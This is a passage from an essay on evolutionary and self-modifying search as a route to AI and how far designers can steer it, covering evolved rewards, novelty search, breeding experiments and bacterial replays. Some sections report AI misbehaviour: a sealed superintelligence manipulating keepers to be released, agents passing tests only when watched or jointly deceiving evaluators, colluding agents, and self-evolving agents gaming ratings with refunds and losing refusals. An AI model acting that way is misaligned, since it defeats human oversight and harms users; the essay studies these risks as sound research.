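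Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the agent sensed and produced a single number, in effect how good the situation seemed. The agent inherited this network and couldn't change it during its life. The action network chose the agent's movements, starting with inherited connections that changed with experience. If the evaluation rose after a move, the agent became more likely to make that move in similar circumstances, and if it fell, less likely.

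An agent learned to seek whatever its evaluation network rated highly, whether or not that was good for the agent. If the network gave nearby plants a high rating, the agent learned to approach food. If a mutation reversed that rating, the agent would learn to avoid food just as well, and would probably starve before it had offspring. Selection could improve the agents' goals only when agents with harmful goals died before reproducing.

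Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of agents and found that those that both learned and evolved did better than those that did only one. They published no statistical tests, no code and few of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt Ackley and Littman's world as closely as they could and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps a run. The table shows the average number of steps before the last agent died, counting runs that reached the limit as 2,000.

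| Version | Average survival, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed random networks | 905 |
| Neither, with random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The rebuilt world confirms the top of the original ranking, but evolution contributed little in runs this short. Populations lasted only about 60 steps longer with learning and evolution than with learning alone, and evolution without learning did worse than wandering at random. The choice of mind mattered more, since populations lasted about 200 steps longer when Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo kept both learning and evolution but replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. A run of 2,000 steps may be too short for selection to have much effect, so we can't infer from these figures what agents would come to want over thousands of generations.

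Harmful preferences can also last. Selection removes an inherited preference only if agents with it leave fewer descendants, and sometimes they don't. The situation that triggers the preference may be rare, or the action network may start out with good habits that the agent doesn't live long enough to unlearn. A harmful preference can also be inherited together with a useful one.

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated prey and predators evolved their reward functions together, in a world where births and deaths depended on how much energy an animal had. Prey can't learn from being eaten, so a useful fear of predators has to be inborn. Prey did commonly evolve something like fear, a negative reward for seeing a predator. But in some cases they evolved a positive reward for it, along with a positive reward for seeing each other, which kept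 them in groups. Perhaps the groups protected them well enough that liking predators did little harm. The designers' single rule for survival thus produced prey with opposite rewards for seeing a predator, so someone who knew only the rule could not have said what a given animal wanted.

### Why the best reward isn't fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the inherited reward that would give an agent the most fitness by the end of its life, and it was usually something other than fitness. This suggests that evolution's substitutes for fitness are not just mistakes that selection has yet to correct.

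In one experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners change between lifetimes, so the agent has to learn where the food and water are. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry, and a meal keeps hunger away for one step. Water gives it no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After each drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at every step.

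The agent learns by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of how much reward each action eventually brings. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave the agent a fixed reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps. The table compares the best function with the fitness it was meant to increase.

| Agent's state | Fitness per step | Best inherited reward |
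|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Fitness is zero in both of the first two rows, but a hungry agent gets 0.04 more reward per step if it isn't thirsty. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average, so it is worth roughly $0.04\times10=0.4$ even if the agent eats nothing in that time, a little less than a meal. An agent with this reward quickly learns that water is worth visiting. An agent whose reward depends only on hunger gets no reward for drinking, so it has to discover that a drink now makes a meal possible several steps later, on the other side of the grid.

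Every reward function that did better than the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, and 0.04 worked best. Some of the other functions made agents so keen to avoid thirst that they kept drinking and ate too rarely.

Given unlimited time, the same learning method would also find the best route if the agent were rewarded only for eating. The inherited thirst helps because the agent has only one lifetime to learn. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claim more generally that a well-designed internal reward can improve the performance of an agent with limited abilities. This agrees with what Hubinger and colleagues say about pain and the stubbed toe, but the support here is an experiment instead of an analogy. It also suggests that better learners should need such rewards less. But an agent that becomes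 a better learner keeps its inherited drives unless selection removes them.

A second experiment produced curiosity in much the same way. Food was inside closed boxes, and it escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of an agent's 20,000 steps. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant whenever a box was half open. Agents with that reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food appeared, they immediately began eating at nearly their full rate. If food had never appeared, they would have had the same reason to keep opening boxes until they died.

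Singh and colleagues checked every reward function on their list, so they found what selection should favour, which an evolutionary search might not reach. Their worlds were also tiny, and the researchers decided in advance which features a reward could depend on. What an agent wants also isn't quite the same as what it is rewarded for. An agent with the thirst reward might come to seek water or the corner where it has always found water, and the two are indistinguishable in a single lifetime. Evolution can therefore produce a reward that doesn't match fitness, and the agent can then learn to pursue something other than that reward.

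### Rewarding fitness directly

A designer could try to close the first of these gaps by making fitness the reward. Our ancestors had no way to track how many copies of their genes survived, but a simulation can count them. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes this for groups of learning agents with simulated genes. In one version, an agent gets a reward for every birth in the population and an equal penalty for every death, weighted by the fraction of genes it shares with the agent that was born or died. For example, it earns 0.8 for the birth of an agent that matches it at eight of ten gene positions. Another version rewards an agent as long as its genes survive somewhere, regardless of the number of copies. The agents have to learn for themselves how to earn these rewards, and the hope is that they will develop cooperation and other social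 behaviour.

The experiments with food and water suggest that such agents would learn more slowly than agents with well-chosen drives, since they would get no signal that water is worth finding until it had affected a birth or a death. The method also matches the agents' goals to the designer's only if she really wants agents that multiply. If she wanted general intelligence and was using survival as a means to it, her agents would still learn to pursue the spread of their own genes.

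## Can a designer keep steering as the search goes on?

A designer who discovers partway through a search that her agents are pursuing the wrong thing can change how candidates are scored, remove some candidates, alter their environment or go back to an earlier generation. If control fades as a search develops, these interventions should work less well late in a run than early.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think the obvious way to steer a search, naming a goal and rewarding progress towards it, fails for the most ambitious goals. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a score based on it helps to guide the search. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argue that the alternative need not be aimless wandering, and they have built searches to show this.

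### The deceptive maze

Their best-known test used simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal, a small evolving neural network to drive it, and a time limit. The usual method scores each robot by how close to the goal it ends up. But in this maze, some dead ends ran close to the goal, while the real route first led away from it. A robot stuck in one of those dead ends therefore scored better than one that had started along the right route.

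Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards robots for ending up where few others have. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. If $k$ is 3 and a robot's nearest neighbours differ from it by 1, 2 and 3, its novelty is 2. Once several robots have ended up in the same dead end, another one that stops there scores almost nothing.

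The table shows how many runs found a robot that could reach the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

Even on the easier maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as a search that rewarded closeness to the goal (18,274 on average, against 56,334). On the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than ignoring the scores.

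Stanley and Lehman's search would probably have succeeded if they had scored it by the distance left to travel along the corridors instead of by closeness, because the dead ends would then have scored badly. But computing that distance requires a map of the maze. Nobody has such a map for general intelligence, so a better score of this kind helps only with goals whose route people roughly know.

A designer who gives up the goal still influences the result through the world and through what she counts as new. The bottom row of the table, the most useful one for a designer, shows the influence of the world. With two outer walls gone, robots could count as novel by wandering in new directions across the empty space outside, and they learned little about the maze. The walls had guided much of the search. The definition of "different" had also guided it. When Stanley and Lehman treated all robots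 at the same distance from the goal as identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

### Picbreeder

Stanley's other main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a page of images, each drawn by a small evolving network. A visitor picked the ones she liked, and the next page showed their offspring. She could publish a result, and others could continue breeding from it. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images in seven years.

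The ancestors of the best images often looked nothing like them. Stanley wasn't looking for a car when he bred a picture of one from another user's picture of an alien's face. The eyes became the wheels. Someone trying to breed a car by keeping only the pictures that looked most like one would have discarded the face.

Stanley and Brian Woolley checked this in 2011 by setting finished Picbreeder images as targets for an automatic search. According to *NOVELEAT*, a later student paper, the search could not reproduce the images to the same level of sophistication. This result, too, depends on how the search measured likeness, and another measure might have done better. Still, the search had an exact target to compare against, which the designer of a general intelligence won't have.

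Picbreeder complicates the argument about control, because people made every selection, and any of them could have ended a lineage by losing interest in it. Yet nobody set out to breed the car. Controlling each step didn't let anyone control where the lineage led, although the breeder could see and reject the result at every step.

### Choosing by eye

Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, put a person back into the automatic search. An earlier version, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining* (2012), describes the procedure. The user watches a population of simulated agents and selects behaviours that look interesting. When she runs out of ideas, she can ask the computer to fill the next generation with novel descendants of the ones she picked. The combination found solutions significantly faster than fully automatic methods, including novelty search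 alone, and the evolved networks were simpler. Woolley and Stanley see this as evidence that human users and automatic search work better together than either does alone.

The person may notice progress that is hard to put in a formula, such as a robot that has begun to turn corners properly even though it finished in a bad place. But she is slow. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials to solve the hard maze, and at five seconds each a person would need 49 hours to watch them all. She also can't judge what she can't see, and watching an agent's path on a screen doesn't show her its reasons for taking it.

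### Categories and entry requirements

MAP-Elites, part of which AlphaEvolve uses for its database, lets a designer put off choosing among candidates. She names some features she wants to vary, and the algorithm divides them into a grid and keeps the best candidate it finds for each cell. Antoine Cully and colleagues used this kind of search for the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. Their grid had five levels of ground contact for each foot, which made $5^6=15{,}625$ cells, and the search filled roughly 13,000 of them. When the team damaged a real robot, the robot tried promising gaits from this collection and was usually walking again in under two minutes.

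The designer can inspect the collection and choose a solution from it, so she doesn't have to know beforehand which kind is best. But every feature she adds multiplies the number of cells, and the method guarantees variety only in the features she named. The highest-scoring gait in a cell stays in the collection even if it wears out the motors, unless motor wear affects its score.

A minimum requirement works differently, because candidates that fail it can't reproduce. Suppose a designer deducts 10 points from an agent's score each time it damages something. An agent that earns 100 points and causes three accidents ends up with 70 and beats a careful agent that earns 60. If the designer instead requires agents to cause no damage, the careful agent wins however much the other one earns. Stanley and Lehman used such requirements to improve novelty search in mazes where robots could otherwise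 count as novel just by wandering off. Stanley and Jonathan Brant later evolved mazes and robots together with little more than two requirements: each robot had to solve at least one maze, and each maze had to be solvable by at least one robot. Both populations grew more complex without any score for progress.

This method is attractive for safety because a candidate that fails the test cannot make up for it with skill. However, some of the starting population must already pass, or nothing reproduces. As with any test, the longer the search runs, the more likely it is to find a loophole.

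### Generated worlds and artificial taste

POET steers through the environment, by producing obstacle courses that are neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. Its best result supports Stanley and Lehman's argument. Clune and his colleagues tried training robots directly on the hardest courses that POET had produced and solved, and then on a series of gradually harder courses leading straight to them. Both attempts failed. POET's own robots had reached their solutions by way of other courses.

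A generator that can build more than POET's hills, gaps and stumps has another problem, because most of what it can produce is pointless. An agent might learn to collect two stones, then three, then four, and each task would count as new and learnable. In 2023 Jenny Zhang, Clune, Lehman and Stanley proposed OMNI, which uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do. OMNI combines that judgment with a measure of how fast the agent is improving at each task. In Crafter, a simple game of gathering and building, agents trained with OMNI learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by improvement alone. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, uses language models to write the code for new environments and check whether they are interesting enough to keep.

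These methods let a designer apply something like her own taste at computer speed. The model learned that taste from human writing, so it may become a poor guide once the agents do things that people haven't written about. People also find many dangerous things interesting, so a designer who wants safe agents would have to have the model assess safety as well. She would then depend on how well it can recognise danger in an unfamiliar system.

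### Muir's hens

Animal breeders can also steer by changing the unit of selection, for example from individual hens to whole cages. Poultry farms often keep several hens in a cage, where some peck others to death. A breeder who picks the best individual layers may make this worse. Suppose a peaceful hen lays 20 eggs a month in a peaceful cage. A bully lays 25, but she reduces the laying of each of her four cage-mates to 10. Her cage produces $25+4\times10=65$ eggs and a peaceful cage produces 100, yet a breeder who looks only at individuals will choose the bully.

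William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, selected whole cages of hens instead. He housed each family together and either bred from the group or rejected it. In results he published in 1996, yearly deaths in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth. Yearly egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, largely because more hens survived. In later comparisons, a commercial strain bred for individual performance had far more deaths in group cages than Muir's birds did.

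Muir selected hens by group, so aggression made a group less likely to be chosen without his having to measure it. The effect was large within a few generations. It helped that the hens in a cage were related, because a hen that didn't attack her neighbours was sparing birds that carried many of her genes.

A developer could likewise score teams of AI agents instead of single agents, so that sabotaging a teammate would lower an agent's own score. This wouldn't protect anyone outside the team. If team members can raise their joint score by deceiving the evaluator together, selection among teams favours teams that do.

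### Selecting for values in a sealed world

David Chalmers has proposed steering directly towards good values. In a 2009 talk, he said simulated evolution was the route to greater-than-human intelligence "where my money is", according to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk. He also thought it the safest route, because people could run it inside a virtual world and watch what happened. In a 2010 article, he developed the idea further and was more cautious.

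Chalmers grants that designers can't directly set the values of an evolved system. They control only the starting state, the algorithm and the process, and he thinks systems evolved to maximise their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species. But designers can select for certain kinds of action, and so produce systems disposed to act that way. Meanwhile, the systems live in a simulated environment with no access to ours. The designers study them and release them only if they prove benign.

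Chalmers himself raises the main objection, which is that a perfectly sealed world would be useless. People have to observe it to learn anything, and whatever they observe affects them. A system far more intelligent than its keepers could work out what to show them so that they let it out. To prevent this, the keepers would have to stop information about humans from getting in, but the design of the simulated world already reveals some. Chalmers concludes that sealing in a superintelligence is almost certainly impossible, but that sealing in its early, less capable ancestors is still worth doing. If the systems might be conscious, switching them off could be a form of genocide, so he suggests slowing the simulation down instead. On this plan, the designers' control would fade because the systems became more capable, not because time had passed.

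The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a critical account of the talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that the talk blurred natural selection with artificial selection. The difference matters here because only a breeder would select for values, and she would need a test that agents can't pass by behaving well only when watched. Such a test can show that a system has bad values more easily than it can show good ones.

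Chalmers returns to confinement in *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to critics. Roman Yampolskiy had argued that people should never release a confined system, even with reason to think it benign. Chalmers doubts this, because someone will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later and it would be better if the first one were benign. That makes the test for values even more important, but his reply to Yampolskiy doesn't include one. Chalmers also relies less on the argument that evolution shows AI is possible than on the argument from copying the brain, partly because of the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described.

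### Drift in agents that modify themselves

Most direct measurements of how a designer's influence fades come from language-model agents that change their own memory, tools or training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let systems with some safety training improve themselves at ordinary work, then tested whether they still behaved safely.

In one experiment, language models invented coding problems and trained themselves on the solutions for 200 steps. The team tested them on a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps and found that safety declined gradually over the whole run. Shao and colleagues note that such declines occur even when the models' self-made training data contains nothing explicitly harmful.

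A customer-service agent declined much more suddenly. It dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and kept a record of what it had done and how they rated it. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. An inspector who visited at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. (The evidence is thin, since the team tracked one scenario and used ten test questions at each check.)

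The largest change was in a coding agent that wrote strategy notes for itself. After three rounds of work on software problems, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Only one of these experiments closely resembles evolutionary search. A program tried out changes to an agent's working procedure for 20 rounds, guided by scores on coding tasks, and the team took the best version. The winning procedure looked harmless, since it only produced three answers independently and then combined them. But refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, and a detailed answer to a harmful request does more harm. Breeders would call the loss of safety a correlated response to selection for coding.

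Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, measured how long deliberate training holds up against later experience. They trained a small language model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems on which the tool wasn't worth using. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points, minus 0.7 for using the tool or 0.2 for reasoning without it, leaving 0.5 points with the tool and 1.0 without. On hard problems a correct answer earned 5 points before the same deductions, so using the tool improved the expected score if it raised the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Each time, the model saw a record of its past choices and rewards.

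The table shows how often the models used the tool on hard problems, before any easy problems and after five rounds. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO rewards the better attempts in a group.

| Model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Hard problems solved at the start | Hard problems solved after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
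| Trained with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

This is one of the clearest published cases of a designer's influence fading. GRPO training at first raised tool use by 12 percentage points, but five rounds later the trained model used the tool less than the untrained one did. The advantage from DPO shrank from 14 points to 4. The model's parameters didn't change during those rounds, and the drift came entirely from the history in the prompt. A designer could therefore undo it by deleting the history, which isn't possible with a population that has evolved for a thousand generations.

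### What stopped the drift

Han and colleagues also ran groups of eight agents that could collude. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, it shrank by 20%. Honest agents kept what they had in either case. Training had made the agents reluctant to collude. Over three rounds, collusion spread when two or four colluders were enough, and died down, often almost to nothing, when six or eight were needed.

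Chance in the first round helps explain this. After GRPO training, agents in the version that needed four colluders colluded 35.7% of the time. If they decided independently at that rate, a group of eight would reach four colluders about 31% of the time but six only about 3% of the time. Every agent saw the result, and in one group five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Between the easy and hard versions, the designers changed whether misbehaviour benefited the agents but kept their training the same.

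Training did hold in a third experiment, in which agents bargained over a number and half the roles called for a higher one, half for a lower one. DPO-trained models kept to their assigned roles for all six rounds, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly abandoned theirs. Han and colleagues conclude that training offers limited protection, but their results vary considerably with the task.

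The fixes Shao and colleagues tried only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and use its own judgment raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety reminder to the combining step raised the refusal rate there from 5.6% to 13.1%. Further safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

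Most of these remedies try to correct an agent after it has changed. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the task for self-evolving systems as controlling which changes persist. A designer could apply something like a minimum requirement, testing every proposed change for safety as well as performance and discarding those that fail. She might have caught the new coding procedure this way, because its effect on refusals was large and easy to measure. Gradual decline is harder to catch. If each of 200 changes lowers a safety score by a tenth of a point, every version will pass a comparison with its predecessor, but the score will fall by 20 points in total. Comparing each version with the original as well would expose the loss.

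### How long the experiments run

None of this shows that a designer's influence fades in general. The drift experiments ran for between 3 and 200 rounds or steps, and in most of them nobody was steering, so they measured how well the original set-up lasted without intervention. These studies also don't test whether the same intervention works less well late in a search than early on, which a designer needs to know.

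People's influence has lasted much longer where they have kept selecting for a trait they can measure. The tamest foxes in Novosibirsk were still growing as a share of the population after 30 generations. Plant breeders at the University of Illinois have selected maize for oil content since 1896, raising it from roughly 5% to more than 20% over about 100 generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving on its fixed benchmark through most of its 80 rounds. All three are directed searches with a stable target, which even the pessimists expect to be the easiest to control.

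The claim that designers' control fades mainly concerns open-ended search, where the evidence is missing for a different reason. Tierra and the artificial worlds that followed it produced surprises at first, but innovation then slowed. Polyworld, for example, a simulated ecology whose creatures evolved to forage and flock, also seems to have run short of new behaviour. Once a search has stopped producing anything new, we can't learn from it whether people could have kept steering it.

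With computers, a researcher can properly test whether a designer's influence fades, because she can copy a whole population at any moment. She could save an open-ended run after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 generations, then apply the same intervention to one copy from each point and leave another copy alone. If the two copies differed less at later starting points, the designer's influence would be fading in that system. She would need several pairs at each point, because two copies can drift apart by chance even without an intervention.

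## Would evolution produce similar minds if it ran again?

A researcher who can copy a whole population can rerun its evolution from the same starting point and see whether it turns out the same way. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Stephen Jay Gould imagined doing this with the whole history of life, by rewinding it like a tape, erasing what followed and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes his prediction that "any replay of the tape would lead evolution down a pathway radically different" from the real one. Gould expected this because he thought the outcome depended on chance events along the way, which is called contingency.

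If evolution ran again, it might produce no intelligence, or intelligence quite unlike ours. A designer who hopes to get general intelligence from evolution needs only intelligence to recur. If she also wants to predict the result from her knowledge of people, the new minds must resemble human ones in their abilities, workings or motives. Conway Morris expects intelligence to recur and to resemble ours, but a replay could easily produce intelligence without the resemblance.

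People also use "contingency" in two ways, as *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out. It can mean an unlikely event, or an event that is likely only if something else has happened first. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains how the second kind arises. The order of mutations has lasting importance only if a mutation's effect depends on which others an organism carries. For example, suppose mutation B helps only organisms that already have mutation A, and mutation C makes A harmful. A population that gets C first may never acquire A or B, even in the same environment as other populations.

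### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. Each population lives in a flask of liquid containing a little glucose. Every day his team moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it multiplies a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. The team also regularly freezes samples, which it can revive later. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, 2018) calls this kind of experiment a parallel replay, because initially identical populations evolve side by side.

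The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. They all came to grow faster on glucose, developed larger cells, and lost the ability to live on ribose, another sugar.

The liquid also contains citrate, which normal *E. coli* can't take in when oxygen is present. After 15 years, one population evolved a way to use it, as Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) describe in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. The citrate users came to dominate their flask and then diversified. After 30 years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability.

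Either a very rare mutation had occurred in one flask by chance, or earlier mutations had made citrate use easier to evolve in that population. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by reviving frozen samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If only chance mattered, early samples should have produced citrate users as often as late ones. Instead, the few reruns that produced citrate users tended to start from later samples, and none started from the original ancestor. Something in the population's history had made the trait easier to evolve, though it was still rare.

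The bacteria evolved to use citrate in oxygen mostly by reusing a gene they already had. The gene codes for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A mutation placed a copy of it next to a genetic switch that is on in oxygen. Leon and colleagues link the long wait to competition, arguing that the population had to keep its potential for citrate use until competition subsided.

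The new trait also changed the environment in this flask, creating an ecology that the other eleven never had. According to *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015), bacteria that couldn't use citrate survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations, living on glucose and on carbon compounds that the citrate users released, before dying out.

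Other biologists dispute what the experiment shows about contingency. Scott Minnich, Carolyn Hovde and their colleagues selected directly for citrate use and got it within 100 generations. Minnich and Hovde say in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that Lenski at first thought his populations all followed the same path and changed his view when the citrate users appeared.

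The two results are compatible. In Lenski's flasks, fresh glucose arrives every day, so a bacterium that can barely use citrate gains little from it. If the glucose runs out and isn't soon replaced, citrate is the main food left, and even a weak ability to use it is a great advantage. The chance of evolving a trait therefore depends on the conditions as well as on the population's history. A designer who ran the same search twelve times and saw a trait once might conclude that the trait was nearly impossible, even though a different food supply would have made it much more likely.

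### Replays on a computer

*Replaying the Tape* (Taylor and Hallam, 1998) reported 19 runs of a digital world called Cosmos. As in Tierra, short programs copied themselves and competed for room, but in Cosmos they also had to collect energy to keep running. Every run began with the same 64 programs and the same settings and lasted 300,000 time steps. The runs differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random choices.

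Most of the useful changes that Taylor and Hallam found either made a program shorter or helped it collect energy. But the runs still ended differently. On a typical measure, such as the number of different types of program, each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others. Taylor and Hallam found almost no significant differences between runs in how much they changed from one checkpoint to the next. They suggest that the runs all evolved in much the same way, and that small differences added up.

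That reading may be too confident. With 171 pairs of runs, chance alone should have made eight or nine pairs look different at the usual 5% level, but on five of the seven measures, none did. The test was probably too insensitive to detect differences in how the runs changed.

Taylor and Hallam recommend nine runs in total, the original and eight reruns, and this advice doesn't depend on that test. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the original, the chance that all eight match it is at most $(2/3)^8$, or about 4%. Taylor and Hallam also warn against applying their results to biology, because the programs were simple and hardly interacted.

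The digital world Avida allows a more direct test of whether a complicated ability recurs, because it can reward programs for doing calculations. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) describes an experiment in which Lenski, Chris Adami and their colleagues gave programs extra processor time for performing logical operations. The hardest operation was to tell whether two binary digits were equal, and easier operations earned smaller rewards. Of 50 populations that started from the same ancestor, 23 evolved the hardest operation, by many routes. None of another 50 populations evolved it when it was the only operation rewarded. Chance determined which of the first 50 populations succeeded, but their success depended on the experimenters' choice to reward easier operations too.

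Further experiments try to measure how much history matters. In *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, Bundy (2021) names adaptation, chance and history as the three ingredients of evolution. To separate them, researchers let several populations evolve in one environment and then move a few copies of each population to a second environment. For example, three copies of population A might end up with scores of 10, 11 and 12, and three copies of population B with scores of 20, 21 and 22. The small differences within each group come from chance, and the large gap between the groups comes from their separate histories. If all six copies had started at 5, the improvement they share would come from adaptation.

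Daniel Wagenaar and Adami did this with Avida in 2004 and found that history mattered more when the two environments were similar than when they were very different. Jason Bundy, Charles Ofria and Lenski later varied how long populations had spent in the old environment. When the new environment overlapped with the old one, a long history had about as much influence on final fitness as adaptation did. When the new environment rewarded different traits, adaptation had more influence than even a long history. Program length, which was under only weak selection, depended mainly on history and chance.

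If minds evolve in the same way, abilities that selection strongly rewards should be the most similar across replays, and features that make little difference to success should be the least similar. Some motives could be among these less similar features. For example, agents selected for reaching red doors might come to seek doors in one replay and red things in another.

### Programs that fight

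Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, found a similar split between what evolved programs do and how they do it. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A warrior might scatter crash-causing instructions through memory, copy itself to many places, or search for opponents before attacking.

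Each run began with a different human-written warrior. A language model then wrote and edited programs until the search found one that did well against it. Each later round searched for a warrior that did well against all the previous ones. Kumar and colleagues tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that they had not trained against, and called each winner's list of scores its phenotype, or behaviour. For the genotype, they used a standard text-comparison tool to convert the program's code into a list of numbers.

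Across 96 runs, the warriors' scores became more alike from round to round, while their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs. Full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds if the trend continued.

The word "behaviour" may also overstate what the experiment measured. Two warriors that beat nearly everyone will have almost the same list of scores, even if one wins by bombing and the other by copying itself. Because warriors got better over the rounds at beating or tying with unfamiliar opponents, some of the convergence could come from rising skill alone. The result is good evidence that the warriors converged in ability, but weaker evidence that they came to fight in the same way.

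All the runs also used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and edit programs. Its tendencies could have led separate runs to the same strategies, and could also have made their code more alike. The code didn't become more alike, but the comparison is crude because two programs can follow the same plan and have different text.

*Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports the same kind of split in viruses, whose evolutionary history affected their genes but not their traits. A designer who reruns a search may therefore get the same ability each time from different mechanisms, and what she learns from studying how one winning system works may not apply to the next.

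### Apes, crows and octopuses

Nobody can rerun the evolution of animal minds, but several lineages have evolved intelligence independently. The table compares three kinds of animal that people often call intelligent.

| | Chimpanzees | Crows | Octopuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor with humans | About 6 to 7 million years ago | About 320 million years ago | Perhaps 500 to 600 million years ago |
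| Example of tool use | Fish for termites with twigs | New Caledonian crows make hooked tools | Some carry coconut shells as shelter |
| Brain | Layered cortex much like ours | Mostly clusters of neurons instead of a six-layered cortex | Most neurons are in the arms |
| Social life | Live in groups with lasting relationships | Often live in pairs and families | Mostly solitary |

Crows are better evidence than chimpanzees of what a replay would produce. Chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history and probably inherited much of their intelligence from the same ancestors as we did. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a small, lizard-like animal, and most of its descendants don't make tools, so crows probably evolved toolmaking separately from us.

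Several studies in *Science* in February 2025 examined how far bird and mammal brains evolved separately. Fernando García-Moreno and his colleagues traced how neurons develop in chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals both process what they see and hear with similarly wired circuits in the forebrain. But the team found that the neurons form in different parts of the embryo and at different times, and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately. Some of the other studies found that certain cell types, especially neurons that inhibit other neurons, had stayed much the same in both lineages. Birds and mammals thus seem to have evolved similar circuits partly by using cell types they had both inherited.

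This is evidence for similar inner workings as well as similar abilities, and it fits the argument that a hard task has few good solutions. But the evidence concerns sensory circuits, and two animals can process what they see in the same way but want different things.

Octopuses are the most distant of the three. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm of little intelligence. Yet octopuses use tools and solve problems, with a body plan and a nervous system very unlike ours. Octopuses also show that an animal can be clever without a rich social life. Most live for only a few years, and the parents die before their young can learn anything from them. An animal that lives like this has little use for gratitude, guilt or a reputation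 for fairness. If an evolutionary search produced something like an octopus, the result would share some human abilities, but the designer would have little reason to expect it to have human motives.

### What arose only once

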